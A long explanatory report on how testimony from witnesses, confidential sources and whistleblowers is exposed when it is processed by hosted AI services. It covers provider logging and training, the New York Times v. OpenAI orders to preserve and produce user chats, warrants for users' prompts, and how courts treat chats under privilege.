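# Protecting At-Risk Informants When Their Testimony Is Processed by AI

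## Who is at risk and what happens to testimony inside an AI service

Informant protection means keeping people safe after they tell an organization something that others may punish them for telling. An informant here is anyone who could be harmed if someone linked them to what they said, such as a witness, a survivor, a journalist's confidential source or a whistleblower. The human rights groups, newsrooms and reporting channels that take such testimony have a duty of care, a legal or professional obligation to avoid foreseeable harm to the people who confide in them.

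For a long time that duty mostly concerned notebooks, tapes, filing cabinets and the discretion of a few colleagues. AI models now transcribe, translate, search and summarize the same material, which saves a great deal of work. HURIDOCS, a nonprofit that makes documentation software for human rights groups, has built machine translation for more than 22 languages and automatic extraction of names, places and dates into Uwazi, a platform used by over 400 NGOs and advocacy projects. In *AI for Human Rights*, its executive director, Danna Ingleton, warns that running such tools on testimony without explicit consent can put the speakers' safety at risk. HURIDOCS works with open-source models, but many other organizations rely on a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers and receives the user's text or audio over the internet. The testimony then passes to a company that the informant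 never agreed to trust and may never have heard of.

### Three informants and the people looking for them

Three invented people will serve as examples. The witness is a market stallholder who saw soldiers shoot two men at a checkpoint. She describes the shooting to a human rights investigator in her own language. The source works in a ministry's procurement office and tells a reporter, who has promised anonymity, that a minister's cousin won a contract without a tender. The employee is a factory technician who reports falsified safety tests through the company's whistleblower channel.

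The state that the witness fears already holds identity registers and its own soldiers' duty rosters, and perhaps the location records of every phone near the checkpoint, but it does not know that she talked. A state can seize devices. Shelton's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* mentions the raid on the home of the *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson. A state can also demand records from a provider. In early 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas about people who had criticized the administration. Meta, Google and Reddit reportedly complied in several instances although no judge had approved the requests, according to Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*. A government with no authority over the provider generally has to go through the provider's home country or break into the provider's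 systems.

The employee's adversary is her employer, which has less general information but knows more about her. It has the shift rota, the list of people who could have seen the test results, and years of her emails to compare with a complaint. It doesn't need a court order to access systems it owns. For example, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states that an employer's administrators can read what staff type into ChatGPT on business accounts. The source in the ministry is in the worst position of the three because his employer is the state.

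A litigant on the other side of a lawsuit knows the case papers and can ask a court to order people and companies to produce more. Corporate lawyers have responded to this risk by removing AI notetakers from meetings before they start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). Prosecutors can seek such orders too. In February 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a criminal defendant to hand over documents he had written for his lawyers because he had already shared them with Anthropic's model Claude, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026).

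Criminals have no legal power to compel anyone. They have leaked passwords, and sometimes a personal interest, as when the testimony names a trafficker.

### What a hosted model does with a prompt

Suppose the investigator pastes the witness's transcript into a hosted model and asks for a summary. The transcript and the request together make up the prompt, which the investigator's computer encrypts and sends to the provider. The provider's server decrypts the prompt, splits it into short pieces of text called tokens and turns them into numbers. The server then combines these numbers with the model's weights, a very large set of fixed numbers, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete.

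Answering a prompt does not change the model's weights, so the witness's testimony does not become part of the model at this stage. But while the model processes her testimony, the text is readable on a computer that someone else controls, and an intruder or insider with enough access could copy it. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that trains journalists in digital security, most stand-alone AI tools do not offer end-to-end encryption, which would prevent the service itself from reading what users send.

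Storing the prompt is a second event, separate from answering it. The provider's software writes the prompt, the answer and the account details to a provider log on disk, usually to detect abuse or to show users their past chats. This extends the exposure from a few seconds to weeks or years, during which a thief can take the log or a court can demand it. A court case can also bring a legal hold, a duty to keep data past its normal deletion date because the case may need it. Answering and storing overlap slightly, because OpenAI may keep an encrypted intermediate form of a prompt on the processing machine for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests, according to its developer page *Your data*.

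Training is a third event, and it can come months later. The provider runs stored text through a program that adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts that text better. Fine-tuning is a smaller version, in which an organization trains an existing model further on its own documents. Either process can leave details from single records in the weights, and anyone who can query the model might then extract them. Nobody can delete one witness's details from the weights as they would delete a file. Freedom of the Press Foundation has not seen attackers extract such details to any meaningful extent in the real world, but it still advises journalists to keep identifying details about sources out of publicly accessible models because the exposure has no end date.

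Providers treat the three events separately, and anyone reading their terms should too. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API, the connection developers use, unless the customer opts in, but by default it logs most of that data for up to 30 days. In the consumer version of ChatGPT, it may train on conversations unless the user opts out. A company that says it doesn't train on your data may therefore still store it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out separate promises to eligible customers about retention, staff review and training. Even if OpenAI keeps all of them, its servers still have to process the readable text to answer.

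### One interview from recorder to report

The investigator records the witness's forty-minute interview on a phone. The table shows what happens to the interview after that, assuming the organization uses ordinary hosted tools throughout. Metadata are facts about a file or message other than its content, such as who sent it, from where and when.

| Step | Copy made | Who holds it | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
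| Recording | Audio file, and a second one if the phone syncs to a cloud account | The investigator; perhaps the cloud company | Time, length, device, sometimes location |
| Upload | Audio on a server | The transcription company and the cloud company whose servers it rents | Account, IP address (which shows roughly where the user is), device ID, time |
| Transcription | Text, often split by speaker | The same companies, plus any subcontractors | File type, size and length; with some tools a voiceprint |
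| Translation | A second text | The translation provider | Account, IP address and time again |
| Summary | The whole transcript as a prompt, plus the answer | The model provider | The same, plus labels from abuse-detection software |
| Search index | Passages of the transcript, their numerical form, often a list of people and places | The organization or its index provider | File name, uploader, time |
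| Published report | Quotations without the name | Everyone | Author, date, place |

The second and third rows involve the most unseen people. Freedom of the Press Foundation examined the four transcription services that journalists mentioned most (Descript, Otter.ai, Rev and Trint) and found that all of them have the technical ability to open the audio and transcripts. Each also relies on other firms. Otter sends data to OpenAI and Anthropic for processing. It also trains its own transcription model on customers' recordings after separating them from names and email addresses, but this doesn't remove names spoken in the recording. Rev trains on customers' data unless they opt out, and it also sells human transcription by a pool of more than 60,000 freelancers. One of them told OneZero in 2019 about a favorite file, in which a journalist interviewed a prisoner, used his name throughout, and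 then said that parts of the conversation would stay anonymous. Rev binds its freelancers to confidentiality, and the prisoner may not have been harmed, but a stranger knew his name and what he had said in confidence. None of the companies publishes figures on how often authorities ask for data.

An organization with some technical skill can skip these services and send audio straight to a model provider, where retention depends on the step. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the company stores no content from requests to transcribe audio or translate it directly. Pasting the finished transcript into a text model to translate or summarize it creates a log that lasts up to 30 days, though approved customers can get stricter terms. Uploaded files and hosted search indexes stay until the customer deletes them. The provider can therefore keep no recording of the witness's voice, which identifies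 her better than anything else, but still hold a searchable version of her words for years because nobody remembered to delete it. An adversary would find the index the most convenient copy to use, particularly if software has already extracted the people, places and dates.

The metadata in the table belong to the investigator, since the witness has no account with any of these companies, but they can still help a state find her. An upload at 4:10 on a Tuesday afternoon, from an IP address in her district, suggests where and when an interview took place, and a state with phone location records can check who was near the investigator in the hours before. Metadata can also leak without the content. *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a security researcher showed in August 2026 that any user of tl;dv, an AI meeting recorder, could list every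 meeting on the platform. The flaw exposed no video or transcripts, but it did expose the organizer's email address, the time and the joining code for 181,874 meetings, about a thousand of which were in progress at any given moment. The researcher joined two of those calls uninvited. Even a list of when a human rights group held its calls would be useful to the people it investigates.

By the last step, the organization has removed the speaker's name, but the report still quotes "a stallholder who was at the northern checkpoint on the morning of 3 March". Each of those details is a quasi-identifier, meaning that it doesn't name the speaker but narrows down who it could be. Only four stallholders may fit the description. Linking such a text back to a particular person is called re-identification.

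### AI that arrives inside other software

Testimony often reaches an AI model without anyone choosing to upload it, because the AI is a feature of a program that the organization has used for years. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Using AI safely as a journalist* explains that a single click on "summarize" in Google Docs can send an entire document to Google's model Gemini. Google apparently does not train on data from paid Workspace plans, but it may train on data shared through a personal account, and many journalists switch between the two without noticing.

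Phones and laptops also vary in how much data their built-in AI sends off the device. Apple's handles most simple requests on the device, while Copilot on Windows and Gemini on Android send a good deal of data to servers that Microsoft and Google can access, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation. In February 2026, the European Parliament's technical staff switched off such features on lawmakers' devices until they could establish how much data was being sent, Computing reported. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read and summarize conversations in Apple's Messages app, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*. A reporter who installs it may give a hosted model access to a source's texts.

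For the employee, the most likely leak is internal. Microsoft 365 Copilot draws only on files that the person asking already has permission to open, but in many companies staff can open far more than anyone intended (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). Before such assistants, a complaint saved in a badly configured folder was fairly safe because a manager had to go looking for it. Now the manager can ask for a summary of recent problems on the team and get the complaint in the answer. Confidentiality labels help only when the software enforces them. In January 2026, engineers identified an error that let Copilot Chat summarize emails marked confidential (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). The error affected messages in users' own sent and draft folders, so it did not show one person's mail to another, but the rule meant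 to keep those emails from the AI had failed.

Meetings are the hardest case, since the informant cannot inspect the other person's computer. Some notetakers join a call as a visible participant. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Granola instead captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so nobody else on the call can see it. The plaintiffs also allege that on some plans Granola uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models by default. Only the customer can opt out of this, not the other people on the call. A court has already dismissed one version of a similar complaint about Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, because the plaintiffs could not identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended the complaint. An informant would also struggle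 to show what had been accessed, and a court victory years later would be of little use to her.

### Threats and safeguards

Testimony in an AI service faces three main threats. The first is to the stored log, which someone can steal, demand in court or keep from being deleted through a legal hold. The second is memorization, in which a model stores details from particular training records. Someone can later extract those details or detect that the records were in the training data. The third is an inference attack, which works out something that nobody stated, such as who is speaking or whether a record was in the training data. This kind of attack may need only the published report.

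Organizations have four main safeguards. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. Differential privacy (DP) mathematically limits how much any one record can change what a computation, such as training a model, reveals. A number called the privacy budget, written ε, sets this limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. On-premise deployment means running the model on machines the organization controls, so no provider receives the testimony, but the organization must secure it. Confidential computing runs the model on someone else's servers but processes the data inside protected hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it.

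## The New York Times v. OpenAI: a court order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The judge issued the order in a copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Several other news publishers later joined the suit. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats passages from them to users.

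Testing that allegation requires reading what ChatGPT wrote to people, which OpenAI keeps in its provider log. In the discovery stage of a US civil suit, each side must hand over relevant material it holds, no matter who wrote it. A company facing a suit must also stop destroying such material, and this duty is the usual reason for a legal hold. In a brief that December, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the ChatGPT users were not parties to the case and had no opportunity to object.

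### Why deleting a chat did not help

OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025, a year into the suit, the publishers complained that it was still deleting chats. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises discovery in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. According to Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May, she asked instead whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted, and what would legally prevent it from doing so. Almost four months later, OpenAI had not answered, so she ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

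OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little. Wang (2025) rejected this three days later in a second *Order*. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to erase everything. If many people did that, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying. The district judge, Sidney H. Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

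Deletion therefore gave the court a reason to order OpenAI to keep the chats. The log shows the same deletion whether a reporter erased a source's testimony to keep him safe or another user erased a chat to hide a way around a paywall. Someone would have to read both conversations to tell them apart.

### Which customers the order covered

In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, listed the affected products. The table lists them alongside a sample of 20 million chats that the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over. That sample came only from consumer accounts, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025).

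| Product | Under the order to keep deleted data? | In the 20 million sample? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| API on standard terms | Yes | No |
| API with zero data retention | No | No |

The order covered ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers as well as free users. It also covered businesses using the standard API, so it applied to the prompts of a human rights group that had built its own transcript search on that API.

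Enterprise and ZDR customers were unaffected by the order for different reasons. Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that it did not cover Enterprise chats. According to the publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI maintains that it does not have "possession, custody, or control" of those logs. But the customer's administrators decide how long to keep the chats, and a court could demand them from the customer. OpenAI never logs ZDR prompts, so it had none to preserve. For everyone on standard terms, OpenAI's policy promises deletion within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise, and the order prevented that deletion for four and a half months.

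The developer Simon Willison expected some API customers to move to providers whose retention policies a court had not overridden. Moving helps only if the new provider stores less data. According to OpenAI, Anthropic offered to hand over an entire sample of five million prompts and answers in a separate suit brought by the music company Concord.

### What OpenAI still has to keep

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025), OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The exception depends on where the request came from, so it would not cover an interview that a Berlin human rights group's investigator summarized while in Tbilisi.

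OpenAI must also still keep chats from accounts associated with 89 web domains that the publishers listed, wherever the user is. Most of the domains belong to small news sites, but the list includes the Indian daily *Deccan Herald*. If OpenAI's search linked a reporter's account to the paper's domain, a source's words will remain on OpenAI's systems even after the reporter deletes them from ChatGPT.

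Lightcap wrote in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data from April to September, and that OpenAI would not turn it over "at this time". Some of that data may no longer exist. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang's order, and in February 2026 she described compliance as an open issue. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were mischaracterizing events. If the publishers are right, some informants are safer because OpenAI violated the order, but neither the informants nor the people who typed in their words can find out whether those chats were deleted.

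### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The hold required OpenAI to keep chats, and the publishers also wanted to read some of them. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer to prepare 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024.

OpenAI wanted to search this sample for the publishers' text and hand over only the matches. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats out of 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI offered data on what kinds of things people used ChatGPT for, but not the conversations. The publishers asked for the whole sample, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it.

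By her reasoning, every chat was relevant. Chats that repeat an article bear on the publishers' claims. OpenAI claims fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes other than repeating articles. The remaining chats bear on that defense. Even a conversation about soldiers shooting two men at a checkpoint would be relevant, as evidence of how people use ChatGPT.

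Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang accepted the privacy concerns as sincere but considered three safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would hand over 20 million logs rather than tens of billions, it would de-identify them first, and a protective order from the court would limit who could see the logs and what they could do with them.

OpenAI appealed to Stein, relying on a 2010 decision in which an appeals court stopped the handover of thousands of wiretapped calls because nobody had first separated the relevant calls from the private ones. Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that he held the privacy interest was weaker here because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case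 requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) reports that by mid-February the same court had cited his reasoning when ruling in another case on whether AI chats are confidential.

The argument fits an informant badly. The reporter volunteered the conversation to OpenAI, but the source confided only in the reporter.

When OpenAI asked for the logs of the Times's internal AI tool, the newspaper invoked reporters' privilege, the legal protection for journalists' confidential material, and Wang declined to order their release. OpenAI complained that outsiders who used ChatGPT for investigative journalism got no such protection. OpenAI was arguing in its own interest, but the complaint is fair, because the Times was in court with lawyers to raise the privilege, while a freelancer with equally vulnerable sources would not have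 known that her chats were in the sample.

### The order for 88 million more

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She left her detailed reasons for a later opinion. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the parties were to discuss privacy measures at a confidential conference, so outsiders could not judge how strong those measures would be.

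These logs were copies that OpenAI had made for its own purposes. The News Plaintiffs describe sets of 78 million and 10 million de-identified conversations, which OpenAI's staff collected for a project on how ChatGPT reproduces copyrighted text. The larger set existed by June 2023. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that this set had been available for them to inspect since April 2025, almost a year before Wang ordered its production. The publishers reply that OpenAI had either forgotten it was there or buried it.

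Such copies weaken any promise about how long a provider keeps chats. If de-identifying a chat cuts its link to the user's account, deleting the original later probably won't remove the copy. An organization that asks a provider how long it keeps logs should also ask whether staff copy them into research datasets.

### How much the protections would help an informant

Suppose the reporter pasted notes from the interview with the ministry source into a ChatGPT Plus account in October 2023. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations from the period, that chat had a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample of 20 million. A newsroom with 500 such chats would have had about a 40% chance that at least one was included. The real odds may be lower, since Wang said only "tens of billions", which could mean more than 20 billion.

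De-identification would remove the source's name, contact details and identifying numbers. OpenAI told the court in sworn statements that its process is not designed to remove private details that do not directly identify anyone. The notes might still describe a procurement officer who watched a contract go to the minister's cousin without a tender, and his colleagues could probably guess who he was. OpenAI noted in its brief that after AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them. AI models can now do much of the work of identifying someone this way.

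OpenAI tried heavier redaction, but it failed in court. When OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, its software had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per log. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, according to the News Plaintiffs. Redaction that would protect a source also tends to remove text a litigant needs, and in this case the judge insisted on readable text.

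Restricted access would help the source most. The publishers' outside lawyers and hired consultants could read the sample, but only under controls. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that these are designed to stop them copying or printing irrelevant chats. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the sample to a group of authors suing in parallel. None of these people has a reason to look for a ministry official, and the ministry cannot search the data. The risk is different when someone demands a named user's prompts, because the person asking already knows whom to look for.

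A Times spokesperson went further and told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). That is too strong, since the handover gave strangers access to private conversations and gave thieves another place to steal them from. But there is no public evidence that either the hold or the handover exposed an informant.

A similar order could put the factory technician in more danger if the company suing the AI provider were her employer. Its lawyers would then read a sample that might contain her complaint. A protective order could forbid them to tell their client, but she would depend on them to obey it.

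### Where the case stands

In September 2026, the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked the court to rule in its favor ahead of a possible trial (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). In its brief of 23 October, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 instances of word-for-word copying in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 conversations (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample, alleging that OpenAI deleted or replaced a tenth of the chats they had selected.

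The requests for a ruling without trial were still pending on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At a trial, the lawyers might want to show individual chats to a jury, and OpenAI has promised to oppose any use that could further harm users' privacy. The 2025 agreement sets no deadline for OpenAI to delete the chats it still holds.

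## Warrants and subpoenas for a named user's prompts

In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for a user's data. Homeland Security Investigations wanted to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers with the agent. That text probably appeared in only one account, so it could help investigators find the user without a name.

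They asked OpenAI for the names, addresses and payment details attached to that account, and for the user's other conversations. The Stanford surveillance-law scholar Riana Pfefferkorn recounts in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

### Searching by prompt and searching by name

Police usually ask a company for a known suspect's records, but in the OpenAI case they already had the record and asked whose it was. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, and it is risky because the same words can lead to many people. A warrant for everyone who searched for a street address could identify an arsonist, but also a taxi driver and party guests. Pfefferkorn considers the OpenAI warrant properly limited because the combination of a specific prompt and long answers was very unlikely to match anyone else. But a company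 that can find one account from a prompt can presumably also list every user who typed something similar. OpenAI requires government requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts, but it is unclear how the company would apply that rule to a broader warrant.

This kind of search is most dangerous to an informant who uses a chatbot herself. If the factory technician polishes her anonymous complaint in ChatGPT before submitting it, the complaint will match an answer in her account almost word for word. Whoever holds the complaint then has the text to search for, as the agents did. The stallholder never typed anything, but police could ask for every account that mentioned a shooting at the northern checkpoint, and the investigator's would be among them.

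An adversary who already suspects a particular reporter can request that person's prompts by naming the account. According to Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the FBI did this with a warrant to the AI company xAI for a known suspect's prompts to its model Grok.

### How often governments ask

In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 13 government requests for content, meaning prompts, uploaded files and answers. It received 75 in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received far fewer. Non-content requests cover details such as the account holder's name, email address and payment information. Emergency requests come without a court order or subpoena, and a company may answer them if it believes that someone could die or suffer serious injury. The numbers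 in parentheses show how many requests led to disclosure, which OpenAI's 2026 figures don't include.

| Company and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

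Requests to OpenAI for user content grew elevenfold in eighteen months, and the company disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025. Such requests are still very rare for a service that had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The average user faces little risk, but a reporter who investigates the government faces more, and her account may hold the words of dozens of sources.

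The counts omit several kinds of demand. US law lets companies report national security requests only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0–249, so the true number could be zero or nearly double that period's total of 309. Anthropic publishes its range a year late. The counts also exclude civil subpoenas and demands that agencies serve directly on a newsroom or an employer, as Anthropic encourages them to do. Neither company breaks its figures down by country or by the user's profession, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 84 accounts belonged to a journalist or a human rights group.

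### Whether police need a warrant

Police can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, so it matters whether a subpoena is enough to get prompts. Pfefferkorn argues that it is not, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant for the "contents" of electronic communications. She argues that a prompt is a communication even though no person is at the other end, since courts have treated exchanges between browsers and websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Search queries and entries in web forms have qualified as contents, and by the same reasoning so do prompts and the model's answers.

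The Act covers only companies that transmit communications or that store or process data for the public, and Pfefferkorn thinks AI providers fit at least one of these categories. The Homeland Security agents apparently agreed, since they cited the Act in their application. She concedes that they may have copied the wording from an email warrant.

Lawyers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* largely shared her view, but they warned that a court could rule otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. The Act also has no rule excluding evidence obtained in breach of it. For now, much depends on company policy. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant before giving US police any content, while xAI's policy mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which it requires for prompts.

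The Fourth Amendment could offer firmer protection. It bars unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people generally lose its protection for information they give to a company. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police in Virginia had used a warrant to get data from Google about phones within 150 meters of a robbed credit union, and the Court held 6–3 that acquiring the defendant's location data was a search. The majority reasoned that users had not really shared their locations with Google, because this exposure came with using the phone. It compared the data to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

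*Chatrie* concerned location data, so it does not settle the question for chats. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, would combine it with *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision that required a warrant for emails held by a provider. But Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read *Chatrie* as making protection depend on how sensitive the data are and whether the person shared them because they wanted the company to use them. A prosecutor could argue that ChatGPT users do want this, since OpenAI has to process a prompt to answer it. The better reply is probably that users want an answer but don't want OpenAI to keep the conversation. This is harder to argue if plug-ins or AI agents pass the text to other companies, as the Perkins Coie panel pointed out.

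The Court also left open when a reverse warrant is reasonable. State supreme courts disagree about the closest comparison, keyword searches. Colorado's has ruled that Google searches are private and Pennsylvania's has disagreed, according to NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers. NACDL sees no material difference between prompts and search queries.

Even a firm warrant requirement would give an informant limited protection. Police can get a warrant for an account that probably holds evidence of a crime even if they do not suspect the account holder, and a leak to a reporter may be a crime. Generally only the account holder can object, so the ministry source could not challenge a search of the reporter's chats. In June 2026, a Manhattan judge refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the chats of a man charged with securities fraud, who argued that they would expose his defense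 strategy. Suarez and Mieczkowski note that he may later claim privilege over particular items.

### When the account belongs to a reporter

Reporter's privilege gives journalists an argument that other users lack. David Bodney, a media lawyer interviewed in the Howard Center's *Could journalists' AI prompts be subpoenaed?*, thinks the First Amendment should protect prompts, depending on the circumstances. He compares a prompt to the questions a reporter puts to a source. A reporter subpoenaed in other people's lawsuit has a better chance of resisting than one who is a defendant. If the minister sues for libel over the contract story, the case may depend on whether the reporter knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A prompt she wrote at the time could be stronger evidence of what she knew than her testimony two years later. The same prompt might also contain her notes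 from the source.

Bodney advises newsrooms to decide in advance how long they keep prompts, and to apply that schedule consistently. Deleting them just after the subject of a story has made threats is "terribly risky", because it can look like destroying evidence. Saved prompts may also show that the reporter was fair. For the source, a short schedule fixed in advance is safest, but it doesn't cover the provider's log.

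The privilege does not always protect reporters, even when they are not defendants. The scientist Yanping Chen is suing the FBI and the Justice Department over their handling of information about her. She subpoenaed Catherine Herridge, who had reported for Fox News on an FBI investigation of Chen. A judge ordered Herridge to name her sources and fined her $800 a day when she refused. The fine is on hold while Herridge asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Stern's *The Supreme Court Has a Chance to Defend Confidential Sources* (2026).

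In early 2026, the Justice Department issued a grand jury subpoena to journalist Matthew Cole, demanding his sources for a *New York Times* story about a failed military operation in North Korea. It also secretly obtained his phone records. In July a magistrate judge recommended rejecting Cole's challenge, and a district judge was due to hear the dispute on 19 November, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources*.

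In 2023, federal agents secretly searched the Google and Twitter accounts of Tim Burke, a Florida journalist who had exposed unaired footage from a Fox News interview. The searches became public only in September 2026, through a lawsuit Burke filed. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ's secret search of journalist's accounts omitted press law*, prosecutors had not told the judges who approved the warrants about the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which limits searches of journalists' materials. Congress passed that law after the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper. The law offers little protection if the judge doesn't know that the account belongs to a journalist or that the law applies.

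None of these demands is known to have included AI prompts. But agents who already demand a reporter's records from phone companies and Google have an obvious reason to demand her AI chats too, which may include interview notes and her questions about them.

The best-known attempt to get a newsroom's prompts is still OpenAI's demand, in the copyright case, for the logs of the Times's internal AI tool. MediaPost's *OpenAI Imbroglio* reports that 512 employees had used the tool. Magistrate Judge Wang refused the demand in *In re OpenAI* (2025), finding it disproportionate to the needs of the case and Times staff's use of AI irrelevant to whether OpenAI copied the paper's articles lawfully. Her refusal did not rest on reporters' privilege. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (2025) reports that reviewing and producing the logs would have taken three months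 and cost nearly $1 million. OpenAI objected that October, arguing that the Times's own use of its models amounted to "powerful party admissions" that the models are transformative, MLex (2025) reported.

Wang's reasoning would do little to protect a reporter facing a libel suit, because prompts about the disputed story would clearly be relevant. No government is publicly known to have demanded a journalist's or human rights group's prompts from an AI company. Such a demand could have been made in secret, though, since the Homeland Security warrant was sealed at first and Burke's searches took about three years to become public.

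### Whether a chat counts as confidential

Privilege usually depends on keeping the material confidential, and judges disagree about whether a chat with a hosted model qualifies. In the February 2026 case *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that documents the defendant had written with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had used it on his own initiative. Rakoff also relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to government authorities. In his view, even information that had been privileged lost its protection when Heppner shared it with Claude. FBI agents already had 31 of the documents from a search of Heppner's home, so they did not need to ask Anthropic for them.

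If a court applied that reasoning to reporters, they could lose the privilege by pasting a source's notes into a consumer chatbot. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) criticize the ruling and ask what it means for a defendant who used an AI translator. A human rights group has the same problem if it uses a hosted model to translate the stallholder's interview for its lawyers.

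Several civil courts have since ruled the other way under the work-product doctrine, which protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. That protection is harder to lose because it generally ends only if the person discloses the material to an opponent or makes such disclosure much more likely. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for a man's entire ChatGPT account. A New York judge quashed the subpoena in June 2026 and wrote that it was "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy when using such tools, according to *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

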